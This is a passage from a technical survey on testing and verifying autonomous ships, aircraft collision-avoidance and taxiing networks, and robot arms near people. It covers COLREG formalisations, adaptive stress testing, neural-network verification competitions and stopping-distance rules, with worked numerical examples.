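Krasowski and Althoff rank the rules to resolve conflicts between them. A last-minute emergency rule comes first, the give-way rules share second place and the stand-on rule comes last, so a give-way rule overrides the stand-on rule as soon as it applies. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may break Rule 13(d), under which an overtaking ship must keep clear until it is finally past, however the angle between the ships changes. If a formula used only the current angle, an overtaking ship that drew level on the right would be treated as a crossing ship, and the duty to give way would wrongly pass to the ship being overtaken.

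The three main formalisations of the rules differ partly because they serve different purposes. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2022) formalises the rules to guide a search for failures.

| | Krasowski and Althoff | Torben and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Restrict a learning controller to compliant actions | Score tests and choose the next one | Score tests |
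| Rules | Crossing, head-on, overtaking, standing on, last-minute manoeuvre | Some of the COLREGs, plus safe distance and completing the mission | 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17 |
| Result | Compliant or not | Robustness score | Score from −1 to 1 for each rule |

Krasowski and Althoff's controller can choose only actions that a program has checked against the formulas. In simulation it always complied and never collided, whereas controllers without this restriction often broke the rules and collided even after training. The result holds for two motor ships on the open sea, with no obstacles and perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and speed. The controller satisfies Rule 6, on safe speed, automatically because any speed the ship can reach counts as safe. Pedersen and colleagues' version of the rule lowers the speed limit in poor visibility, in dense traffic and near the shore.

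### Three ships and no quick stop

When three ships meet, the rules can require one of them to take incompatible actions. Pedersen and colleagues simulated a 150-metre ship heading east that met one ship head-on while another approached from the left. Under the rules, it should turn right for the first ship and hold its course for the second. The other two ships took no action.

They scored two solutions. In the first, the ship turned right, passed close behind the crossing ship, and scored −1 on Rule 17 and −0.13 on Rule 8. In the second, it sailed a full circle before turning right, and every score was positive, though two were only 0.01. The perfect 1 on Rule 17 is odd, because the ship had turned through 360 degrees. The crossing ship may already have been inside the seven-minute ring, where a manoeuvre is allowed, or the formula may use the net change of course, which is zero after a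 full circle. An engineer would want to know which explanation is right before trusting the score.

Krasowski and Althoff exclude encounters with more than two ships because the COLREGs do not resolve the conflicts that arise in them, and they argue that regulators need to resolve these conflicts. Müller and colleagues also exclude such encounters. Otherwise, a search for violations would keep finding situations in which every possible action breaks some rule, and those violations would not show whether the controller is at fault.

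A car facing incompatible demands can usually brake. At 8 m/s and a deceleration of 4 m/s², it stops within 8 metres. Müller and colleagues' ship can decelerate by at most 0.12 m/s², so stopping from the same speed would take about 270 metres and more than a minute. Their model doesn't allow the ship to go below 5 m/s. Stopping may also be unsafe, because a stopped ship drifts with wind and current, and its rudder works poorly without water flowing past it. A stand-on ship would also break Rule 17 by slowing down. A ship's fallback therefore has to be a manoeuvre that suits the traffic around it.

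### Predicting untested encounters with a Gaussian process

The open sea has no lanes, so engineers describe an encounter relative to the ship under test. DNV's Ship Traffic Generator takes as input that ship's course and speed, the direction from which the other ship approaches, the other ship's relative speed and the time until they meet (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*).

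Torben and colleagues use a Gaussian process to decide which encounters to simulate. A Gaussian process is a probability model for an unknown function, here the function that gives the robustness score of each encounter. It treats the scores of any group of encounters as jointly normally distributed, with a stronger correlation between similar encounters. For every untested encounter it thus gives a predicted score and a standard deviation. The method runs as follows:

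1. Write the requirements in STL, and choose the numbers that describe an encounter and their ranges.
2. Simulate some encounters and compute their robustness scores.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to these scores.
4. Simulate an encounter with a low predicted score or a high uncertainty, and update the model with the result.
5. Stop if the encounter violates a requirement. Otherwise repeat step 4 until the model predicts, at a chosen level of confidence, that every encounter in the range satisfies the requirements.

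A simplified example with one variable, the angle between the ships' courses, shows how a single simulation can cover its neighbours. Suppose that before any test the model expects a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that a simulation at 90 degrees scores 0.5. A common choice for the correlation between two encounters that differ by $d$ degrees is

$$r = e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

where $\ell$, the *length scale*, sets how quickly encounters stop resembling each other. The predicted score is then $0.5\,r$ and its standard deviation $0.4\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With a length scale of 20 degrees, the prediction at 100 degrees is 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.19. The model is therefore 95 percent confident that the score is above 0.13, and there's no need to simulate that encounter. At 130 degrees the prediction is 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so a violation is quite possible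 and a simulation there would be worthwhile.

The confidence depends heavily on the length scale. Reducing it from 20 degrees to 10 lowers the 95 percent lower bound at 100 degrees from 0.13 to −0.22, so the same simulation is no longer enough to clear the neighbouring case. As with Part-X, the algorithm usually has to estimate such settings from the tests.

The model also assumes that scores change smoothly, and there is good reason to doubt this for ships. Collision-avoidance software may turn a ship right in one encounter and hold its course in another that is almost identical. What the rules require also changes abruptly, for example where a head-on encounter becomes a crossing. A narrow band of failures next to such a boundary could lie between two tests with good scores, and the model would wrongly assign a low probability to failure there. In addition, 95 percent confidence about each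 encounter separately is weaker than 95 percent confidence that no encounter in the whole range fails.

Torben and colleagues tested the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. The method finished in a feasible time and found violations that they consider hard to find by hand or by brute force. Those violations are solid evidence about the simulated system, since anyone can replay them. A run that finds no violations is less convincing, for the same reasons that Part-X's estimates of zero are, and it covers only the variables chosen in step 1.

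### Generating encounters with a constraint solver

Hake and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describe the encounter they want and have a solver construct it, rather than using a fixed list of variables. Their worked example began with a hazard analysis of the 40-metre ship. If a current pushes the ship from behind, its software may overestimate how fast the ship moves through the water. It then sets the engine power too low for the rudder to work well, so a last-moment turn away from an overtaking ship is too small.

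To test for this, they specified an overtaking ship at 10 knots that would hit the slower ship after six minutes, and that begins to turn away but not by enough. The generation has four steps:

1. Draw the encounter as a sequence of phases, each with conditions on distances, angles and speeds.
2. Translate the drawing, together with limits on speed, acceleration and turning radius, into logical and arithmetic constraints.
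3. Have the solver find paths that meet all the constraints. To get another encounter, exclude this solution and run the solver again.
4. Delete the planned path of the ship under test and let its own software steer in the simulator.

The paths are Bézier splines, smooth curves defined by a few control points. Each piece of the curve stays inside the polygon formed by its control points, so imposing a condition on those points can enforce it along the whole piece. This allowed Hake and colleagues to use long steps, covering the six minutes with 18 pieces of 20 seconds each.

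The solver's ship model leaves out wind and current, even though this test is about a current. The simulator adds them later, and they may push the ships off their planned paths. A runtime monitor therefore checks that the simulated encounter still matches the drawing, and engineers discard the run if it doesn't.

This method can produce more varied encounters than Torben and colleagues' method, and is better suited to testing for a hazard that engineers already suspect. But a list of solutions gives no estimate of how much of the possible traffic it covers, and excluding one solution doesn't guarantee that the next will be very different.

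### Opponents that learn

Müller and colleagues feed the failures back into training. Before each round, an optimiser tries to steer a second ship so that the learning ship breaks a give-way rule, making up to 320 attempts per encounter. The second ship must also obey the rules, so it can't ram the first. The resulting encounters go into a pool of 1,024 that the learning ship trains on.

The formula is difficult for the optimiser because a ship that never meets another satisfies "if there is a crossing, turn". The optimiser therefore searches first for an encounter and then for a violation, much as Volvo's engineers track whether a test activates a requirement. The table compares ordinary training on random encounters with three versions of this method, each using a different optimiser. All figures are percentages.

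| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Random encounters: reached the goal | 75.1 | 44.3–46.7 |
| Random encounters: complied, all runs | 95.7 | 96.3–96.6 |
| Random encounters: a rule applied | 21.0 | 33.1–37.6 |
| Random encounters: complied when a rule applied | 78.3 | 89.2–90.0 |
| Falsifying encounters: complied when a rule applied | 35.9 | 71.7–73.3 |

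The improvement nearly disappears when all runs are counted, because no rule applied in most of them. The improvement is real, but the retrained ships reached their goal in fewer than half of the random encounters and still broke the rules in about one in ten cases where they applied. The last row makes the method look better than it is, because the test encounters came from the pools that the retrained ships had trained on. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard for deployment, because training alone cannot guarantee compliance.

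Sitorus and colleagues instead trained a program to steer two other ships towards the ship being tested. They ran the tests in a *co-simulation*, which connects separately built models of the hull, engine, rudder and software through their inputs and outputs. Suppliers can then contribute a model without revealing how it works. The program gives each of the two ships up to five new waypoints, with a limit on how sharply the ship may turn. It gets a higher reward for heading towards an interception and for avoiding abrupt changes of course.

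The collision-avoidance system was deliberately simple. It slowed down and turned right by a fixed angle, and responded to only one ship at a time. The trained opponents caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations used for training. Some of the other 32 could not have ended in a collision, for instance because the opponents were too slow, so they do not show that the system coped well. The opponents did not have to follow the COLREGs, so some of the 68 collisions may be ones that no reasonable system could have avoided. There is also no comparison with opponents that move at random.

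The program sees only part of the simulation, so Sitorus and colleagues gave it a neural network with memory. Over five training runs, it caused collisions in an average of 66.8 percent of situations, compared with 65.2 percent for a similar program without memory. The program without memory caused more collisions in three of the five runs. These results are weak evidence that memory helps. Each training run took about five days or more on 64 processor cores.

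Sitorus and colleagues then changed one detail of the system under test, so that it turned left instead of right. The same opponents now caused collisions in only 19 of 100 situations. After further training against both versions, they caused collisions in 55. A company that reused its trained opponents after a software update could see a similar fall in collisions and conclude that its ship had become safer, when the opponents had only learned to beat the old version.

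## Aircraft collision avoidance and taxiing

Adaptive stress testing, which searches for likely failures, grew out of work on a collision-warning system for aircraft, and by 2018 researchers were applying it to automated cars. A set of small networks that generate turn instructions for a drone, also from aviation, is the best-known test case for proofs about neural networks.

### Searching for likely failures

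Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry a system that detects nearby traffic and, if necessary, tells the pilots to climb or descend. The established system is TCAS. Its successor, ACAS X, became an accepted standard in September 2018. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched prototypes of ACAS X for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other (about 150 and 30 metres).

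If simulated pilots may do anything, a search will always find a collision, because one aircraft can dive into another at the last moment. The trained opponents in the ship tests had the same weakness. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable path to a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_n \in E$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, such as a pilot's change of turn rate, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability density in the current state $s_t$, and $E$ is the set of failure states. A reinforcement learner chooses the disturbances one step at a time and receives the reward

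$$
R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}
$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, for aircraft the closest they came to each other. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a high total means a probable path.

Suppose that $R_E$ is 0 and $d$ is in feet. In one run, the pilots fly normally, the logarithms add up to −10 and the aircraft miss by 900 feet, so the score is −910. In another, odd manoeuvres bring the sum to −40 and end in a near-collision, so the score is −40. A third run reaches a near-collision with less unusual flying and scores −25, the best of the three. With $d$ in kilometres, however, the harmless run would have the best score, about −10.3. Engineers avoid this scale problem, which also arose in the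 gearbox benchmarks, by making $R_E$ large enough.

A search that minimises a robustness score ranks a direct collision caused by implausible flying above a near-collision caused by ordinary flying, because the direct collision violates the requirement by more. Adaptive stress testing ignores the severity of a failure and, once it has found one, uses the rest of the search to look for more probable paths to failure. This requires a probability model of the disturbances, whereas ordinary falsification needs only their permitted ranges.

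Lee and colleagues had a practical difficulty as well. They received ACAS X as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden, so the learner could neither read that state nor return to an earlier one directly. They solved this by letting the learner choose the *seed* of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The simulator then draws the disturbance from its probability model as usual, but the same seeds always produce the same flight. The search builds a tree of seed sequences:

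1. Start a new flight and follow seeds that have led to high totals so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
2. Now and then, add a new seed to the tree.
3. On reaching a sequence that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the flight with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards and update the estimates for the seeds along the way. Keep the best flight found so far.

This method can search any simulator with a controllable random number generator, which helps explain why it was easy to apply to other machines. The drawback is that seed numbers are arbitrary. Seeds 5 and 6 may produce completely different manoeuvres, so the search, unlike a Gaussian process, can't learn that two disturbances are similar.

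### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic and simulated 2,000 flights of up to 50 seconds from each. The search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100. It also found them in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, in which the aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre. Plain random simulation, given the same computing time, found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

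The search began from situations likely to end in a near-collision and looked for the worst that could follow, so the 18 percent is not the risk of flying with ACAS X. In almost six million randomly drawn encounters, the near-collision rate was about 0.017 percent with ACAS X and 0.022 percent with TCAS.

Many of the failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to react to a first instruction. In one encounter, ACAS X instructed the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the pilots received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had received contradictory messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem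 and were working on it.

Other failures depended more on how the simulation modelled pilots. Some simulated pilots manoeuvred against the instruction during the five-second delay, or suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider such flying even rarer than their model implies, partly because the simulation left out the traffic warnings that ACAS X gives pilots before an instruction. The search can only find failures that are likely according to the model.

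A variant compares two systems by running two simulations with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarding cases where one fails and the other keeps the flight safe. It searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten highest-reward flights from each. Of these 27,000 flights, 28 had a near-collision when ACAS X was the system under test, and 39 when TCAS was. Flights from the same start may be very similar, so a better measure is the number of starting situations that led to a near-collision, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. This agrees with the random simulations, but the individual cases are more useful than the counts. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS acted earlier, but ACAS X waits longer to avoid unnecessary alerts and gave its instruction too late.

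### Proofs about a small network

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its designers worked out the best advice for a large grid of situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

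The networks also give advice for all the situations between the grid points, so a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. In these networks, the 300 hidden neurons are ReLUs, which pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. A network with two of them is enough to show how a proof works:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x), \qquad h_2=\max(0,\,-x), \qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

The task is to prove that $y$ stays below 2.5 for every $x$ between −1 and 2.

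*Interval bounds*, the method that takes the least computation, calculates a range for each neuron in turn. $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 3. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it allows $h_1=2$ and $h_2=1$ together, although the first requires $x=2$ and the second requires $x=-1$.

*Case splitting* treats the two states of a ReLU separately. If $x$ is at least 0, then $h_1=x$ and $h_2=0$, so $y$ is at most 2. If $x$ is negative, then $h_1=0$ and $h_2=-x$, so $y$ is at most 1. In both cases $y$ stays below 2.5, which proves the claim. Splitting on $h_1$ also determined the state of $h_2$, so two cases were enough instead of four. With 300 ReLUs there could be up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and a useful verifier has to avoid nearly all of them.

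Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input. It repairs these mismatches one by one and splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex split about a tenth of the ReLUs, it did not need to split the rest.

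Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45 networks. For 42 networks, they proved that the advice is never "no action" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, which took almost eight hours. Checking another property took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the checks on four more networks ran out of time. One network violated a property about when its advice may change, which confirmed a discrepancy with the table that simulations had also shown. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the requirement was at fault. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not strictly guaranteed, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic.

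Verification tools have since become faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem. The property held in 139 problems and failed in 47. The competition has also grown, from eight teams in 2025, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), to 13 tools in 2026. Two people had Anthropic's Claude Code write the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

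In both years, the best tools combined case splitting with *linear bounds*, which they calculate on graphics processors. A linear bound replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it over the whole input range, and another below it. In the example, the upper lines give

$$h_1 \leq \tfrac{2}{3}(x+1), \qquad h_2 \leq \tfrac{1}{3}(2-x), \qquad \text{so}\quad y \leq \tfrac{1}{3}(x+4) \leq 2$$

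This proves the claim without splitting, because $x$ stays in the formula and the two neurons can no longer take their maximum at different inputs. Larger networks still need some splitting, but much less than with interval bounds.

Verifiers can have bugs too. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A claim that a property holds is much harder to check than a counterexample, so Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that another program can verify.

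### From the network to the flight

A proof that a network advises a turn whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching covers only one calculation. The turn could still be in a bad direction or come too late, or the next piece of advice could undo it. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the same networks prevent collisions over a whole flight.

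Reachability analysis follows a set of states instead of a single flight. It begins with every permitted starting state, works out all the advice the networks could give for that set, moves the set forward by one second under each piece of advice, and repeats. If the set never contains a collision, no flight from those starting states can lead to one. The exact set usually becomes too complicated to store, so most methods enclose it in a simpler, larger shape. The proof remains valid, but the shape includes states that the aircraft cannot reach, and this error grows with each step.

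A steering example shows how quickly the calculated range of positions can become too wide. An aircraft starts within 1 metre of a line, and each second its controller corrects half of the remaining offset. After ten seconds it is within about a millimetre of the line. Suppose an analysis calculates the ranges of the offset and the correction separately. The offset is between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so after one second the analysis allows anything between −1.5 and 1.5. It does not account for the correction always pointing back towards the line. The calculated range grows by half every second and reaches about 58 metres on either side after ten. Better methods, such as linear bounds, keep the relation between offset and correction, but they still lose some of it at each step.

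Collision avoidance adds branching, because when the networks' advice differs across the set of situations, the analysis has to follow each possible piece of advice. With five options a second, there could be almost ten million sequences of advice after ten seconds. According to Bak and Tran, other researchers had analysed the ACAS Xu networks forwards in time only for small sets of starting states.

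Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions instead. They also changed the system slightly, by rounding positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. The networks then receive only a finite number of different inputs, so a program can simply run them on each one. The method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups, in the first attempt about 1.27 million.
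2. For each group and the last piece of advice, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would really have given that advice.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which means the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, which is a valid start and therefore a path to a collision.

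If a path turns up, they replay it without rounding. If the collision disappears, they use finer rounding and try again.

The tests made the task easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that followed every instruction at once, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. The search still found collisions within about a minute, and they also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one, a faster aircraft approached from behind while the drone was already moving out of its path, and the networks turned the drone back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as a slight change in the direction to the other aircraft made the angle given to the network jump from −180 to 180 degrees.

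The method produced a safety proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour), after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. This is faster than an airliner, so the proof covers few real drones. The proof applies only to the rounded system, and the method checks for a collision only once per second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, between checks. Bak and Tran note that a more cautious calculation could cover that gap.

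Random simulation would have missed much of what the backward search found. In flights at constant relative altitude, 1.5 million random simulations produced 17 collisions on average, and no collision in 150 million simulations involved a drone flying faster than 453 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with a drone flying at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, most batches of 1.5 million simulations produced no collisions.

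### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing looks forward, and a neural network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle. A conventional controller then steers. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, also wanted to start further away, so they gave the aircraft ten seconds to get there:

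$$F_{[0,10]}\,G\,(|c| \leq 1.5)$$

where $c$ is the distance from the line in metres and "always" lasts until the end of the 30-second run.

The test scenario for TaxiNet is a short program in Scenic, a language in which a scenario is a set of objects with probability distributions for their properties. The program picks a time between 6 am and 6 pm. With a probability of two thirds, there is no rain and any of six cloud types may occur. Otherwise it rains, and the program chooses only clouds that can bring rain. The aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the centre line, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. A list of ranges could not express the link between rain and clouds, so a search over those ranges would waste runs on rain from a clear sky.

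VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, samples situations from this program, runs them in the X-Plane flight simulator and records each run's robustness score. Fremont and colleagues extended Scenic so that a search algorithm can choose some of the values, but random sampling alone found many failures. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55 percent of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent of them.

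The recorded scores helped them find out why. They plotted the score against each property of the situation and found three patterns:

- TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- It veered off the runway at around 1,450 metres, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear.
- It did badly at 2 to 3 pm under a clear sky, although the pictures were bright and sharp.

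By comparing pictures from different times of day, the researchers traced the afternoon failures to the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon failures went away. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle, much like the perfect network in the emergency-brake example. The aircraft then met the requirement in every situation where it had failed before, so the fault was always in the network.

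They retrained the network on new pictures, keeping the training set the same size, and repeated the test.

| Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws from the program | 83% | 0.6% |
| More pictures from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Varied pictures alone brought most of the improvement and removed the dependence on the time of day. The crossing remained difficult. Emphasising it in the training set kept the aircraft on the runway there, but the aircraft still usually strayed several metres from the line, and the network got worse elsewhere. In a separate experiment, the researchers continued training the second network in the table with 20 percent more pictures. Its success rate rose from 82 to 85 percent when the added pictures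 were ordinary ones, but fell to 73 percent when they all came from the crossing. Adding failure cases to the training data therefore does not always help, even when the cause of the failures is clear.

Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 percent failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and TaxiNet was only a prototype. The improvement is also somewhat overstated, because the new training images and the test runs came from the same program, simulated runway and simulator. The diagnosis is more convincing because the researchers tested the shadow explanation directly, although they could not have found this cause in a version of X-Plane without shadows.

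### No formula for a picture of a runway

A proof about ACAS Xu can start by assuming that the other aircraft is between 5 and 10 kilometres away, because distance is one of the network's inputs. An equivalent proof for TaxiNet would have to show that the network's estimate is off by less than half a metre for every picture the camera could take within 8 metres of the centre line. But TaxiNet's inputs are pixels, and nobody has a formula for which pixel values make up such a picture. Bak and Tran's rounding method works for networks of any size, but only if the number of possible inputs is small, and a camera can produce too many different pictures.

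The size of a neural network alone is no longer the main obstacle to verifying it. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each problem was to determine whether small changes to the pixels of one particular picture could change the classifier's result. Such changes leave out most of what happens on a runway, where a shadow can change many pixels by a large amount. One benchmark comes closer to runway conditions by moving the camera. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but some of the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

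One proposed way round this is to put a second neural network, called a *generator*, in front of the first and train it to produce camera images from a few numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP benchmark that uses this approach with an image-based taxiing controller. The generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its angle and two numbers representing other changes in the surroundings, and passes its image to the controller. Together they form a network with four inputs, which verifiers can handle as they do the ACAS Xu networks. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, which involved checking whether the controller stays close to a simple linear approximation. A reachability analysis could use the approximation in place of the network, but these results don't yet prove that the taxiing is safe.

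The result depends on the generator producing every image that matters. Two numbers can't represent all combinations of cloud, shadow, rain and tyre marks, and a generator trained on morning images would probably never produce the afternoon shadow. The proof would then be correct but wouldn't cover the failure that Fremont and colleagues found.

The other proposal is to bound the error statistically. Two of the tools in VNN-COMP, NNV and n2v, offer *conformal prediction*, which scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. To apply it to TaxiNet's estimates, engineers could collect 999 pictures with known positions, measure the network's error on each, and sort the errors. The 990th smallest error is the bound, and the error on a new picture has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding it. If the bound is 0.4 metres, engineers can replace the network in their analysis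 with "the true position, plus or minus 0.4 metres" without having to describe any pictures.

The calculation is valid for any network, but it assumes that the new picture comes from the same mix of conditions as the 999. If those were all taken in the morning, the bound gives no guarantee at 3 pm. Even with the right mix, the 1 percent is an average, so the network could be accurate almost everywhere and still be wrong every time at the runway crossing, which an aircraft taxiing the full length of the runway will always pass.

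A run also contains many pictures. With one per second for 30 seconds, the chance that at least one error exceeds the bound could be as high as 30 percent. Engineers can avoid this by collecting 999 complete runs and using the largest error in each, which takes far more data. But the pictures in a run depend on how the aircraft steers, so engineers would have to collect the runs again for a new controller.

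## Robot arms working beside people

An industrial robot arm has a simpler fallback than a ship or an aircraft. It can usually stop within half a second and stay still, and a person who bumps into a stationary arm is unlikely to be hurt much. Much of the safety problem is therefore deciding when to stop. Engineers of automated cars have a well-known rule for this, and robot engineers have a different one. Both rules start from the machine's stopping distance, but they depend on very different assumptions about other people.

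### The car rule

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with a proof that nobody collides if everyone follows them. The simplest rule is for a car following another in a single lane. It comes from the worst case that the rear car has to expect:

1. The front car, travelling at $v_f$, suddenly brakes at its hardest rate $b_{\max}$. It comes to rest after $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$.
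2. The rear car, travelling at $v_r$, needs a reaction time $\rho$ and may be accelerating at a rate $a$ during that time. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$.
3. The rear car then brakes at a gentler rate $b_{\min}$, which takes a further $(v_r+a\rho)^2/(2b_{\min})$.

The rear car needs a gap as long as its own travel minus the front car's:

$$d = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

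Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second reaction time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The front car covers 25 metres, so the safe gap is 40.4 metres.

This calculation compares only the final positions, but the cars could in principle touch earlier. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, goes through the possible cases. As long as the rear car brakes more gently than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough.

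The proof for a whole journey is by induction. While the gap is larger than $d$, there is no collision. When the gap shrinks to $d$, the rear car begins its response, which ends with either a safe gap or the car at rest. Each stretch of driving therefore starts from a safe state. The rule also lets a computer check a claim about the future at any moment by comparing two distances.

### The robot rule

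The equivalent for robots is *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors track people near the robot, and the robot has to stop before anyone can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives the required distance as a sum, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* quotes as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

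The table shows this calculation for a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's approach while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| $S_r$ | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| $S_s$ | The robot's travel while braking steadily | ½ × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.10 |
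| $C$ | How far a person can reach into the sensor's field before it detects them | assumed | 0.20 |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the person's measured position | assumed | 0.05 |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's own position | negligible | 0.00 |
| $S_p$ | Total | | 1.20 |

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses these speeds and this stopping time for the UR3, a small arm, and gives a distance of about 0.8 metres. The walking speed comes from another standard, ISO 13855.

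The person's approach accounts for two thirds of the 1.20 metres, so the robot's stopping time matters more than its speed. Doubling the arm's speed while keeping its stopping time at 0.4 seconds would add only 0.15 metres. Doubling the stopping time at the original speed would add 0.74 metres, because the person keeps walking while the arm stops.

The result is only as accurate as the stopping time and stopping distance used. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a larger arm, the UR10e, before adding the person's position error and the intrusion distance. It uses a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.05 metres. But an arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, five times as far. The three inputs are configurable safety limits, and an arm is unlikely to meet all of them at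 full speed. For another robot, *Safe physical HRI* (2019) measured a stopping time of 0.43 seconds, and the allowance for the person's approach alone was 0.85 metres.

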